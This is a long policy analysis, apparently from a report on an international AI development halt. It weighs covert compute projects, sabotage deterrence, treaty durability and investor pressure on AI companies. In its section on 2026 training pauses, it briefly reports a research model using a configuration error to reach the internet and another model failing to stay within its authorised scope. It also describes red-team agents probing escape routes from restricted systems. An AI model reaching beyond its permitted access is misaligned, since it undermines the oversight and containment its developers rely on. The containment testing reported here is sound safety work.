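A covert project with any of the three chip stocks would reach the danger level within ten years if methods improved threefold a year, but not if they improved at half that speed or slower. With 500,000 chips, a project needs methods to improve at least 2.1-fold a year to finish within a decade. With three times as many chips, it still needs 1.9-fold. Slowing research therefore does more to stop the project than finding two thirds of its chips.

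The results in the second row are less secure than those in the others. At half speed, the project with 500,000 chips would finish in 9.6 years instead of 16 if its chips never failed. If dangerous AI needed a tenth as much compute as assumed, the project would finish in 9.2 years even with failures. A smuggler who kept supplying a few new chips would have a similar effect. But a halt that banned research would leave the project to discover better methods by itself, on a shrinking stock of chips, which would push it towards the lower rows. Under Plan A, it could read everyone else's published methods, although regulators would be trying to slow the development of those methods.

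If discovery took 11 years on average, as it has historically, others would have a 42% chance of finding a six-year project before it finished and a 77% chance of finding a 16-year one. They would also need time to respond. About two and a half years passed between Pasechnik's defection and Yeltsin's order. A delay that long would lower the chance of stopping the project in time to 28% for the six-year project and 71% for the 16-year one. If better monitoring cut the average time to discovery to three years, the six-year project would have a 69% chance of being stopped, even with the same delay.

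### Deterrence by sabotage

A government that finds a covert project could sabotage it without waiting for diplomacy. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state making a bid for sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to do this, because they would otherwise risk being dominated by that state or killed by an AI that nobody controlled. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

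Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a rival first spies on an AI project, then covertly interferes with its training runs, then attacks it openly through computer networks, and as a last resort bombs its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make these steps clear in advance, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war. They also want data centres built far from cities. Unlike the plans that depend on a treaty, MAIM requires only that governments fear each other's AI and have some ability to damage it, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe is already the case.

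In Gan's model, a country caught cheating falls back to a race worth 1.0. If sabotage left it with only 0.5, the chance of discovery needed to deter it would fall from 32% to about 26%, because (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 0.5) ≈ 0.26. Rivals would still have to find the project and judge how close it is to success. If they strike too early, they may provoke a conflict over ordinary research, and if they wait until they are certain, they may be too late to stop it.

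Whether a covert project can be stopped also depends on how powerful the target is. Israel could bomb a Syrian reactor without risking nuclear retaliation. When Britain and the United States learned the extent of the far larger Soviet biological programme, they protested in private. An American president who discovered a secret Chinese AI project would be in a position more like theirs. Covert sabotage might be less dangerous than bombing, but China could repair the damage and carry on.

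Even if MAIM deters states today, it might not for long. According to an OpenAI paper, the closest precedent for AI may be the early Cold War, when new technologies forced governments to rethink their security over decades, with close calls and a great deal of luck. In the 1960s, submarines made nuclear deterrence steadier by giving each side missiles that the other couldn't easily find. Hidden AI projects would instead weaken deterrence, since a state can sabotage only what it can find. As methods improve and a project needs fewer chips, there will be less to detect and bomb, and a developer could afford to protect it better.

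Technical change could also help searchers, for instance if AI became good at spotting suspicious purchases or patterns of electricity use. Nobody knows whether this would outweigh the added difficulty of finding covert projects as they get smaller. A freeze on chips and limits on research would slow that shrinkage, so deterrence by sabotage might last longer alongside a halt than in place of one.

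### Evidence that officials have to act on

Officials have to interpret what monitoring finds, and one critic of Plan A argues that this is the plan's weakest point. An official who has to judge whether missing computing time is an accounting error or part of a secret training run may be under great pressure to find an innocent explanation. Mutual threats can deter deliberate cheating, but they don't ensure that officials interpret ambiguous evidence honestly. Plan A itself describes possible failures of this type. In some of them, the monitoring works but regulators defer to the companies they oversee, or a leader decides it is time to press ahead and dares the others to stop him.

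Syria shows how hard it can be to decide whether to act, even with good evidence. In 2007 American intelligence agencies were very confident that a building there was a nuclear reactor, but had little confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because they hadn't found the other parts of one. President George W. Bush declined to bomb the reactor for that reason, and Israel bombed it alone. Bush had invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because he believed it had revived its weapons programmes. American investigators later found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

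False alarms would be a problem even for honest officials with good instruments. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a covert project exists in a given year, and that monitoring raises an alarm in 80% of years with a project and 5% of years without one. After an alarm, the chance that a project exists would be only about 46%. A president might reasonably refuse to attack a nuclear power on those odds, and a government that wanted to preserve the halt would have a strong incentive to call the alarm a mistake.

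An alarm with those odds is a much better reason to demand an inspection than to launch an attack. Baker and colleagues point out that if a state refuses to cooperate, the others can presume a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, and that a treaty can make the refusal itself a breach. Officials would then only have to show that inspectors had asked to enter a site and been turned away. They would still have to decide how to respond, and a state might cooperate only in part, as the Soviet Union did when it allowed visits to some of its laboratories but kept others closed.

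## Whether a halt survives changes of leadership

The officials who have to act on an alarm may not be the ones who agreed to the halt. The American presidency changed hands five times in the thirty years to 2026. A thirty-year halt would probably span about as many changes of president and at least one change of leader in China, and any new leader could decide to end it.

### Why promises are hard to pass on

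Governments are most likely to agree to a halt when something has frightened them. In Plan A, a series of alarming AI models leads them to agree. The fear fades once the models stop coming, but companies keep giving up revenue and patients keep going without medicines that better AI might have found. Nobody can see the benefit, because it is a catastrophe that doesn't happen. A president who takes office fifteen years later inherits the losses without having felt the alarm, and may reasonably wonder whether the danger was ever real. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, because the leaders who agree to the halt can't bind their successors to it.

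Powerful countries find it especially hard to make believable promises. No court could make the United States or China keep a halt, for example. According to Wikisum, an archive of graduate students' reading notes, the political scientist Peter Cowhey in 1993 compared modern great powers to medieval monarchs, because both can always go back on their word.

International law requires states to keep their treaties, but many treaties let a member leave after giving notice. MIRI's draft requires twelve months' notice, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars most countries from having nuclear weapons, requires three. In practice, an American president can leave a treaty without a vote in Congress, although joining one requires approval by two thirds of the Senate.

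A halt can also weaken if one side expects the other to withdraw. If Chinese officials thought the next American president would withdraw from the halt, they would have the same reason to hedge as if it had an expiry date. Semafor compared Plan A to a fairy tale in which the world's leaders suddenly put aside politics, self-interest and greed. For a halt to last, their successors would have to put these aside too.

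### How alliances end

There are no statistics on AI halts, but there are some on military alliances, which are also burdensome promises between governments. *Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun, 2006) followed 304 two-country alliances formed between 1816 and 1989. By the end of 2001, members had broken or renounced 105 of them early and had replaced another 75 with agreements that imposed different obligations. So members chose to end 59% of the alliances early. Of the rest, 47 ran their course, 33 ended because a member lost its independence, and 44 were still in force or had been replaced by a new agreement on the same terms. The alliances that ended had lasted 9.3 years on average.

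Dividing the 180 early endings by the total years that all the ended alliances lasted gives an annual hazard of about 7.4%. That is too high, because it leaves out the years in which the other 44 alliances held. If those had lasted thirty years each, the hazard would be about 4.8%. An agreement would have a 10% chance of lasting thirty years at the higher rate and a 23% chance at the lower one.

Leeds and Savun also estimated how various circumstances changed the risk.

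| Circumstance | Effect on the risk at any given time |
|---|---|
| A member's share of world power has changed by more than 10% | Early end: up 88% |
| The outside threat to a member has fallen by more than 30% | Early end: up 62% |
| A member's political system has changed | Early end: up 53% |
| The members are democracies | Violation: down 55% |
| One member is a major power and the other isn't | Violation: down 59% |
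| The agreement also covers non-military matters | Violation: down 62% |
| The agreement has a fixed term or exit conditions | Renegotiation: up 168% |

The first two factors in the table make a long halt harder to sustain. Over thirty years, a country's share of world power can easily change by a tenth, and AI-driven growth could cause such a change much sooner. A successful halt also makes the threat look smaller. The effects multiply, so an agreement with a 3% annual hazard would have a hazard of 5.6% after a shift in power, and 9.1% if the threat had also faded. If both changes came at the start, its chance of lasting thirty years would fall from 40% to 6%. The finding about threat is weaker because it loses statistical significance with a cutoff other than 30%.

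In these data, a change of political system means a clear move towards or away from democracy, so an ordinary election doesn't count. Even after a revolution, a new government may either renounce or keep the old one's agreements. The Soviet government renounced all of Russia's alliances in 1917, but in 1991 the Russian government promised to keep all of the Soviet Union's agreements.

Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, studied how more ordinary changes of leader affected two-country alliances between 1919 and 2001. When a leader with a different base of support came to power in a non-democratic state, the state became more likely to abandon its alliances early. Such changes had no effect in democracies. On this evidence, a succession in Beijing would threaten a halt more than an election in Washington would. But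 Xi Jinping's successor would probably come from the same party and might rely on much the same people, making the change smaller than those that ended alliances.

The finding about democracies may not carry over to a halt. An ally has to do little unless there is a war, but a country under a halt gives something up every day, so new leaders have more reason to reconsider a halt than an alliance. Democracies may also keep their alliances partly because they are careful to promise little, and a halt would require them to promise a great deal.

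The research is more useful on how to write an agreement. Governments broke ratified treaties about as often as less formal agreements, but renegotiated the treaties less. That would be a drawback for a halt with a compute cap, because the cap has to keep falling as methods improve. Regular renewal dates would give governments a chance to lower the cap, but also a chance to let the whole agreement lapse. Tying the halt to trade or other benefits looks more promising, and Plan A does something similar by letting both countries grow rich under the deal. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, members were more likely to break alliances that required a lot of joint military organisation in peacetime, perhaps because they quarrelled over the arrangements. Joint inspection of data centres might cause similar quarrels.

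### Four commitments that ended and three that have lasted

Individual cases show more of what new leaders do with the promises they inherit. The table counts years up to December 2026.

| Commitment | Years | New US presidents who inherited it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | 30 | 6 | The United States left in 2002 |
| New START (2011) | 15 | 3 | Expired in 2026 |
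| Iran nuclear deal (2016) | 2 | 1 | The United States left in 2018 |
| US executive order on AI (2023) | 1 | 1 | Revoked in 2025 |
| US moratorium on nuclear test explosions (1992) | 34 | 6 | Still in force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1970) | 57 | 10 | Still in force |
| Bans on cloning people, in many countries (1998) | 29 | – | Still in force |

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. The first five presidents to inherit it kept it, but the sixth, George W. Bush, gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal in December 2001. He argued that the Soviet Union no longer existed and that the country needed protection from smaller hostile states. His reasons fit Leeds and Savun's results well, because both the balance of power and the threat had changed since 1972.

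Under the Iran nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in exchange for relief from sanctions, and international inspectors kept reporting that it was complying. The next US president, Donald Trump, had campaigned against the deal and withdrew the United States despite those reports. A country that complies with a halt can't count on its compliance to persuade the other side's next leader to keep to the agreement.

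President Biden's executive order on AI was much weaker than a halt. It mainly told government agencies to write guidance, and it required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. But the government's AI testing institute, which the Biden administration set up at about the same time, survived under a new name, CAISI.

The American moratorium on nuclear test explosions began as a nine-month pause that Congress imposed in 1992. Presidents of both parties have continued it, even though the Senate refused in 1999 to ratify a treaty that would have made it permanent. In October 2025 Trump said he had ordered nuclear testing to resume, but his energy secretary said a few days later that the tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

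The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty made it permanent in 1995, and by 2025 only North Korea had announced that it was leaving. In 1998, a year after scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep, the Council of Europe opened a treaty against human cloning for signature. Dozens of countries have banned it, although the United States has no federal ban. Nobody is known to have cloned a child. But in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited, which broke a closely related taboo, and a Chinese court sent him to prison.

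### What the lasting ones have in common

Countries give up little by keeping any of the three lasting commitments. The United States had carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests before it stopped, so its scientists could maintain its weapons using old test data and simulations. Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty either didn't want a bomb or had a nuclear-armed ally. Very few people want to clone themselves, and no government expects to fall behind its rivals by banning human cloning.

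It also helps a halt survive changes of leadership if breaches are easy to detect. Seismometers around the world can detect all but the smallest underground nuclear explosions, and a DNA test could expose a clone. Permanent staff help too, because their work continues whoever is in power. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and another international body runs the seismometers.

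But neither visibility nor staff explains why some commitments lasted and others ended. Missile defences need large radars and launch sites that satellites can easily see, and the United States still left the treaty that limited them. The Iran deal had inspectors from the same agency, and New START had inspections and a joint commission, but neither agreement lasted. The limits on cloning have lasted without any international inspectors. A better explanation is how much a country gives up by complying, because visibility and staff help prevent cheating but can't stop a president from openly abandoning a commitment that seems too burdensome.

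An AI halt would require giving up a great deal, and the sacrifice would probably grow as people imagined what better AI could do for them. Letting people keep today's models would reduce the sacrifice but not eliminate it. A halt could still be as easy to keep as the test moratorium if leaders believed that breaking it would endanger their own country, as in Carlsmith's example of a rush that carries a 50% risk of extinction. The halt would then depend on each new leader believing in the danger.

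That belief might strengthen with time. In the AI Futures Project's discussion, one of Plan A's authors suggested that after a few decades the public might understand AI better and the burden of proof might have shifted to those who wanted to build superintelligence. Matthew Barnett sees a similar prospect as a danger, warning that a ban would entrench itself. The test moratorium is some evidence that the burden of proof can shift this way, since each president has had to justify ending it rather than continuing it.

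### What thirty years would require

The seven commitments lasted a combined 168 years, and four of them ended. That makes an annual hazard of about 2.4%, close to the 2.3% that would give a halt an even chance of lasting thirty years. At 2.4%, the chance would be 49%, but this estimate depends heavily on which commitments are counted. Leaving out the Non-Proliferation Treaty would raise the hazard to 3.6% and lower the chance to 33%. Counting only the four commitments that ended would raise the hazard to 8.3% and lower the chance to 7%.

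The risk of a halt ending may be better measured per new president than per year. Excluding cloning, new presidents inherited these commitments 27 times, and in four of those cases (15%) the commitment ended before the president left office. At that rate, a thirty-year halt that faced five new presidents would have a 45% chance of surviving them all. A ten-year halt might face only two and would have a 73% chance.

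The seven cases are famous ones, however, not a random sample. People remember the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it lasted and the Iran deal because it collapsed, and forget hundreds of duller agreements. Three of the four endings also came under Trump, so they may reflect one president more than presidents in general. The alliance data are more trustworthy because Leeds and Savun chose their cases by fixed rules, and those data suggest a hazard two or three times as high as the seven cases do.

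A halt also faces dangers other than changes of leadership. If those changes were the only threat, a halt could pass through five new presidents, each with a 13% chance of ending it, and still have an even chance of lasting thirty years. If the other dangers together added as much risk again, each president's chance of ending the halt could be no more than about 7% to keep those odds, which is less than half the rate in these cases.

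### Where Washington and Beijing stand

For now, neither government supports a halt. In September 2026 Trump signed an accord on "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI, with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary and covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed in December to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. None of these commitments limits how capable a model may be, and a later president could let the accord lapse without repealing anything.

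Trump calls the accord morally binding but insists that nobody can put the brakes on AI, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026). In October he created a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to keep the United States ahead. The force has told AI laboratories to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). In November Trump told other leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen that the United States would oppose "anything to control or stifle SI". He also said the technology had some bad elements and needed careful management, as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reported.

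Xi talks more about cooperation, but he isn't asking for a halt either. He has urged other countries to take advantage of open-source AI and offered to help developing countries build up their own. That would make a later halt harder, since nobody can recall published weights.

In September, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi also agreed that people should always take part in military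 decisions that involve AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes China's official news agency, which reported that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI "under human control".

How long a halt lasts would depend largely on Trump and Xi. Trump told Xi that their countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and Xi will turn 76 that year.

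Congress could make American policy more durable by passing a law, because a president can't revoke a law alone. In the November 2026 elections, Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a group on AI safety, though they also want to preserve American leadership. Even if every Democrat supported a treaty, it would still need the votes of at least 11 Republican senators.

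Policy can also change under the same president. In December 2025 Trump's administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, and by May 2026 it had approved almost 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. Nvidia later stopped its H200 shipments to China. In November, during a scandal over the Nvidia chief executive's affair with a suspected Chinese agent, the administration moved to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in other countries. Lawmakers from both parties now want to write chip controls into law, and one bill would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. A later Congress could repeal even a permanent ban, but only with the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

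## Commercial and investor pressure inside the leader

A halt also has to survive opposition from the companies it restrains. Developers and their suppliers have bought chips, signed contracts and sold shares expecting models to keep improving, so stopping would cost them money from the first day. If the leading actor is a company, it would have to maintain the halt while losing money itself. If it is a government, the companies will lobby it to let them resume development.

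### What it costs to stop

An idle chip loses value because newer chips soon do the same work more cheaply. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a count reported by Tom's Hardware. If they write this off evenly over five years, what they bought loses $145 billion of value a year, or about $400 million a day, whether or not it is used. The figure is rough, because buildings last longer than five years and the companies use much of the equipment for ordinary business. It also depends on chips continuing to improve. If a halt froze chip design, today's chips would hold more of their value.

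Developers that rent their computing have to keep paying for it during a halt. Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to chips and servers since late 2025 and owes the money regardless of business conditions, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The total nearly doubles if it includes contracts that are cancellable or only planned. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic owes Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036 and expected to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026. At that rate, leaving the SpaceXAI chips idle for six weeks would waste about $4.3 billion.

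The leader's income is uncertain because customers pay mostly for what they use, and many can stop at any time. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic told investors slow growth could leave it short of cash and cause it to default on its financing. Staff can also leave, especially those who joined to build stronger models or who hold shares that a halt would make less valuable.

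The largest loss would probably be in the share price. Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, a rate of $68 billion a year. When it sold shares to the public in November, investors valued it at around $1.5 trillion, or 22 times that annual rate, because they expected it to grow. If a halt led them to value it at only five times revenue, the company would be worth $340 billion and its shareholders would have lost almost $1.2 trillion. The multiple of five is only an illustration, but any believable long halt would cause a large fall, even if Anthropic kept every customer.

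### Selling the models that already exist

A halt that bans only training costs much less than one that also bans the use of existing models. Suppose half of the equipment losing $145 billion in value a year had been used for training and research, and the other half for serving customers. A training ban that left the first half idle would waste $72.5 billion a year, though companies could reduce this by using some of the idle chips to serve customers. Banning use as well would leave all the equipment idle and end the income that pays for it.

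Keeping customers is harder for a company that halts alone. According to Yeni Şafak, models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one quarter. Six months into a halt, Anthropic would have no models that new. The table shows what might happen to its revenue under three kinds of halt.

| Kind of halt | Anthropic's revenue after six months, at a yearly rate |
|---|---|
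| All developers stop training but keep selling | Up to $68 billion |
| Anthropic alone stops training but keeps selling | Perhaps under $14 billion |
| All developers stop training and selling | Nothing |

The middle row assumes that customers would spend no more on older models than they do now. That is close to a worst case, since many who buy the newest model would buy an older one if it were the best available. But customers would also have reasons to switch to a competitor. Moonshot offers its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, and Anthropic could not respond with a better model during a halt. If every developer stopped, customers would have no newer model to switch to, although prices might still fall as cheaper models caught up.

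Anthropic could survive for some time even with no sales. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calculates that the company had $131 billion on hand before it listed, and its new shares brought in about $105 billion more. If its $417 billion computing bill fell due evenly over six years, it would owe about $70 billion a year, and its reserves would cover a little over three years of payments. If sales stayed at $68 billion a year, they would nearly cover the computing bill but leave nothing for wages or other expenses.

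OpenAI has less financial room to sustain a halt. It has committed to buy about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, on annualised revenue of about $50 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Spread evenly over four years, the commitments come to about $188 billion a year. If revenue stopped growing, the $130 billion OpenAI held at the end of September would cover the gap between revenue and commitments for less than a year. The bills probably rise over time, which would give it somewhat longer, but it would soon have to ask its suppliers for better terms. Oracle and Nvidia rely on OpenAI as a major customer, so they too would have reason to want the halt to end.

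### One company listed, the other waiting

Anthropic (2026) filed for its public offering on 26 October. WLRN's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the company sold shares at $83 each and, including private sales to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, raised more than $107 billion. This was the biggest public offering in history. Trading began on 19 November. The shares fell below $83 at one point but were about 45% above that price by early December.

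OpenAI filed confidentially for a public offering in June and had expected to list within the year, but Altman told Fortune that it wouldn't rush to go public, according to Estrada (2026) in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*. It now hopes to list in the first half of 2027. The Financial Times, as cited by the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網 in *傳OpenAI募資受阻 IPO延至明年上半年*, reported that OpenAI was struggling to raise $20 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had wanted $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more. Its operating loss in the latest quarter was about $13.5 billion, compared with $567 million at Anthropic.

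Anthropic's stock market listing gave it money that could see it through a long halt, while OpenAI lacks such funds. But the listing also gave Anthropic a public share price, which staff and suppliers can watch fall within minutes of an announcement. An unlisted company has no public share price to worry about, but if it loses billions of dollars a quarter, it has to keep persuading new investors to fund it, and a halt would make that harder.

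### The pauses of 2026

Both companies held back some work in 2026 despite these pressures. The first pauses followed the July attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI shifted resources to safety when it paused part of its frontier training. Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

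| Company | What it held back | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it meant to release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks, announced on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October |
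| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved in September |
| Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | From November until at least January |

OpenAI's September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and ways to move between machines, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI patched the flaws, tightened its network and resumed training.

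OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training three weeks earlier. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had described several weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes.

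By early December OpenAI had been running frontier training again for two months. It had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, but it released GPT-6.1 Sol and later GPT-6.2. Anthropic was still holding off on pre-training its next model.

These pauses show that a company can stop valuable work on short notice, and no investor is known to have forced either company to restart. But nearly all the pauses lasted only days or weeks, and both companies kept selling their existing models. A company that stops to repair a security fault knows roughly when it will finish, whereas nobody knows how long it would take to learn to control superintelligence.

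The next pause may be harder for OpenAI. Its annualised revenue didn't grow between the end of September and the end of November, when it was nearly 20% below the company's internal forecast. People familiar with the matter blamed this largely on the weak reception of GPT-6.2, not on the pauses. Still, managers who have just missed a sales target because of a disappointing model will find it harder to postpone a better one.

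### A pledge that lasted 29 months

In September 2023, Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for its own conduct. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous capability. Version 3.0 removed this promise on 24 February 2026.

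*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ...". He argued that if Anthropic paused while less careful companies continued, the world would be no safer and someone else would take the lead. The company replaced its earlier commitment with safety goals that it calls ambitious but not binding, and it now publishes regular risk reports. According to the newsletter Memorandum, it would now pause only if it led the field and the risk of catastrophe was material.

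A clear leader could still meet those conditions. But with American developers so closely matched, Anthropic could usually argue that it had no clear lead to give up.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have thought the promise was binding. One commenter on the piece had thought so because Anthropic employees, in almost every conversation, called the policy an explicit commitment and told him to hold the company to it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had basically given up on hard commitments, but he preferred an open reversal to a silent one.

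Anthropic raised $30 billion in the same month it dropped the promise. The timing doesn't show that investors asked for the change, and Kaplan's reason would apply to any company with rivals, even one with no investors. The episode is better evidence of how easily a company can change its own rules. The change log of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between February and 8 July. A halt that depends on such a policy lasts only as long as the company's managers think it wise.

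### What a charter or a trust can do

A company can try to put decisions such as a halt beyond the reach of its investors. OpenAI had done this by leaving control with a non-profit board that had no duty to make money. On 17 November 2023 the board removed Altman as chief executive, saying he hadn't been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no vote, but it offered to hire OpenAI's staff, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to accept. Many of them also expected to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

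A board that ordered a halt could face the same threat, though this dispute was about something else. The directors had full legal authority but lost because the staff could take their skills elsewhere. The board would have had more leverage if every other developer had stopped as well.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its public purpose and the interests of people it affects alongside shareholders' profits. This gives them legal protection if they choose to halt, but doesn't require them to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue them for getting the balance wrong. OpenAI accepted a stricter rule when it reorganised in October 2025. On questions of safety and security, its directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

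Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a trust with five trustees who have expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security, and whom the company tries to insulate from any financial interest in Anthropic. The trustees elect a majority of the board. On most other matters, the seven founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes through a single special share, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Ordinary shareholders therefore couldn't vote to end a halt that the founders and trustees supported.

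However, Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. They also own a lot of Anthropic stock. The founders alone sold more than 23 million shares in the public offering, worth about $1.9 billion at the offer price. If he is right, some of the people with the most to lose from a halt could stop the trustees from imposing one. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) says it is unclear what would happen if the trustees decided the founders were no longer devoted to safety.

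Suppliers can influence a company whatever its share structure. Google and Amazon own stakes in Anthropic, rent computing power to it and resell its models. Even without casting a vote, they could press a halted Anthropic to resume development, for instance by refusing to renegotiate contracts it could no longer afford.

### Government money

A government could remove the pressure from private investors by buying the leading developer, but it would then have its own financial and military reasons to continue development. Norway owns two thirds of the oil company Equinor, and the revenue is one reason Norwegian governments have kept producing oil while asking the world to burn less. The United States began the Manhattan Project, which had no shareholders, largely for fear of a German bomb, but continued the work after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

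A government could instead leave the companies in private hands and pay them for their losses. Germany did this when it closed its nuclear power stations early. After a decade of dispute, it agreed in 2021 to pay four utilities about €2.4 billion. Paying for idle AI equipment would cost far more, at $145 billion a year, but that is only about 2% of US government spending. Congress might well agree to pay it if it was frightened enough to order a halt, but would be much less likely to pay shareholders the trillions they could lose when growth stopped.

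Compensation would matter most in the early years. Equipment bought in 2026 would be fully written off after five years, and Anthropic's contracts with SpaceXAI run out in 2029. If companies stopped buying chips, the money they had tied up in idle hardware would shrink each year, and investors who bought after share prices fell would have suffered no loss.

Suppose commercial pressure gave a halt a 5% chance of ending in each of the first five years and a 1% chance in each year after that. If nothing else threatened the halt, it would have a 60% chance of lasting thirty years, compared with 21% if the annual risk stayed at 5%. The 60% figure assumes that pressure fades as past investments lose value. It might not, because companies could still profit from restarting, and those profits could grow if companies were allowed to keep adding chips.

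### A rule for every company

In 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the signers included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and that they thought no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Altman said OpenAI had helped word the petition. In June Anthropic had called for a way to coordinate a pause worldwide, and in September Amodei asked for an extra year or two.

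Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no developer had solved the problems of controlling and monitoring AI well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in protest at what he considered a reckless race. The head of the company's alignment science team publicly supported him. By threatening to quit in 2023, OpenAI's staff restored a chief executive who wanted to build quickly. Three years later, a company that resumed development too soon after a halt might also face resignations.

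These people mostly asked for a coordinated slowdown, which is weaker than a halt. A rule for everyone would remove their main reason for not acting alone, and it could even save the companies money. Much of their spending on new models is meant to keep customers from switching to a rival, which would be unnecessary if all training stopped. Cigarette makers were in a similar position when the United States banned their television and radio advertisements in 1971, because much of that advertising was meant to win smokers from one another. An industry-wide ban on training might suit OpenAI, which has large losses, if its suppliers agreed to reduce what they charge it.

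Even under a common rule, AI companies would lose the growth they expected. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on hopes for AI, so pension funds and ordinary savers would lose money too. The companies would no longer have to fear their rivals, but they would all gain if governments relaxed the rule for everyone, and they could lobby for that together.

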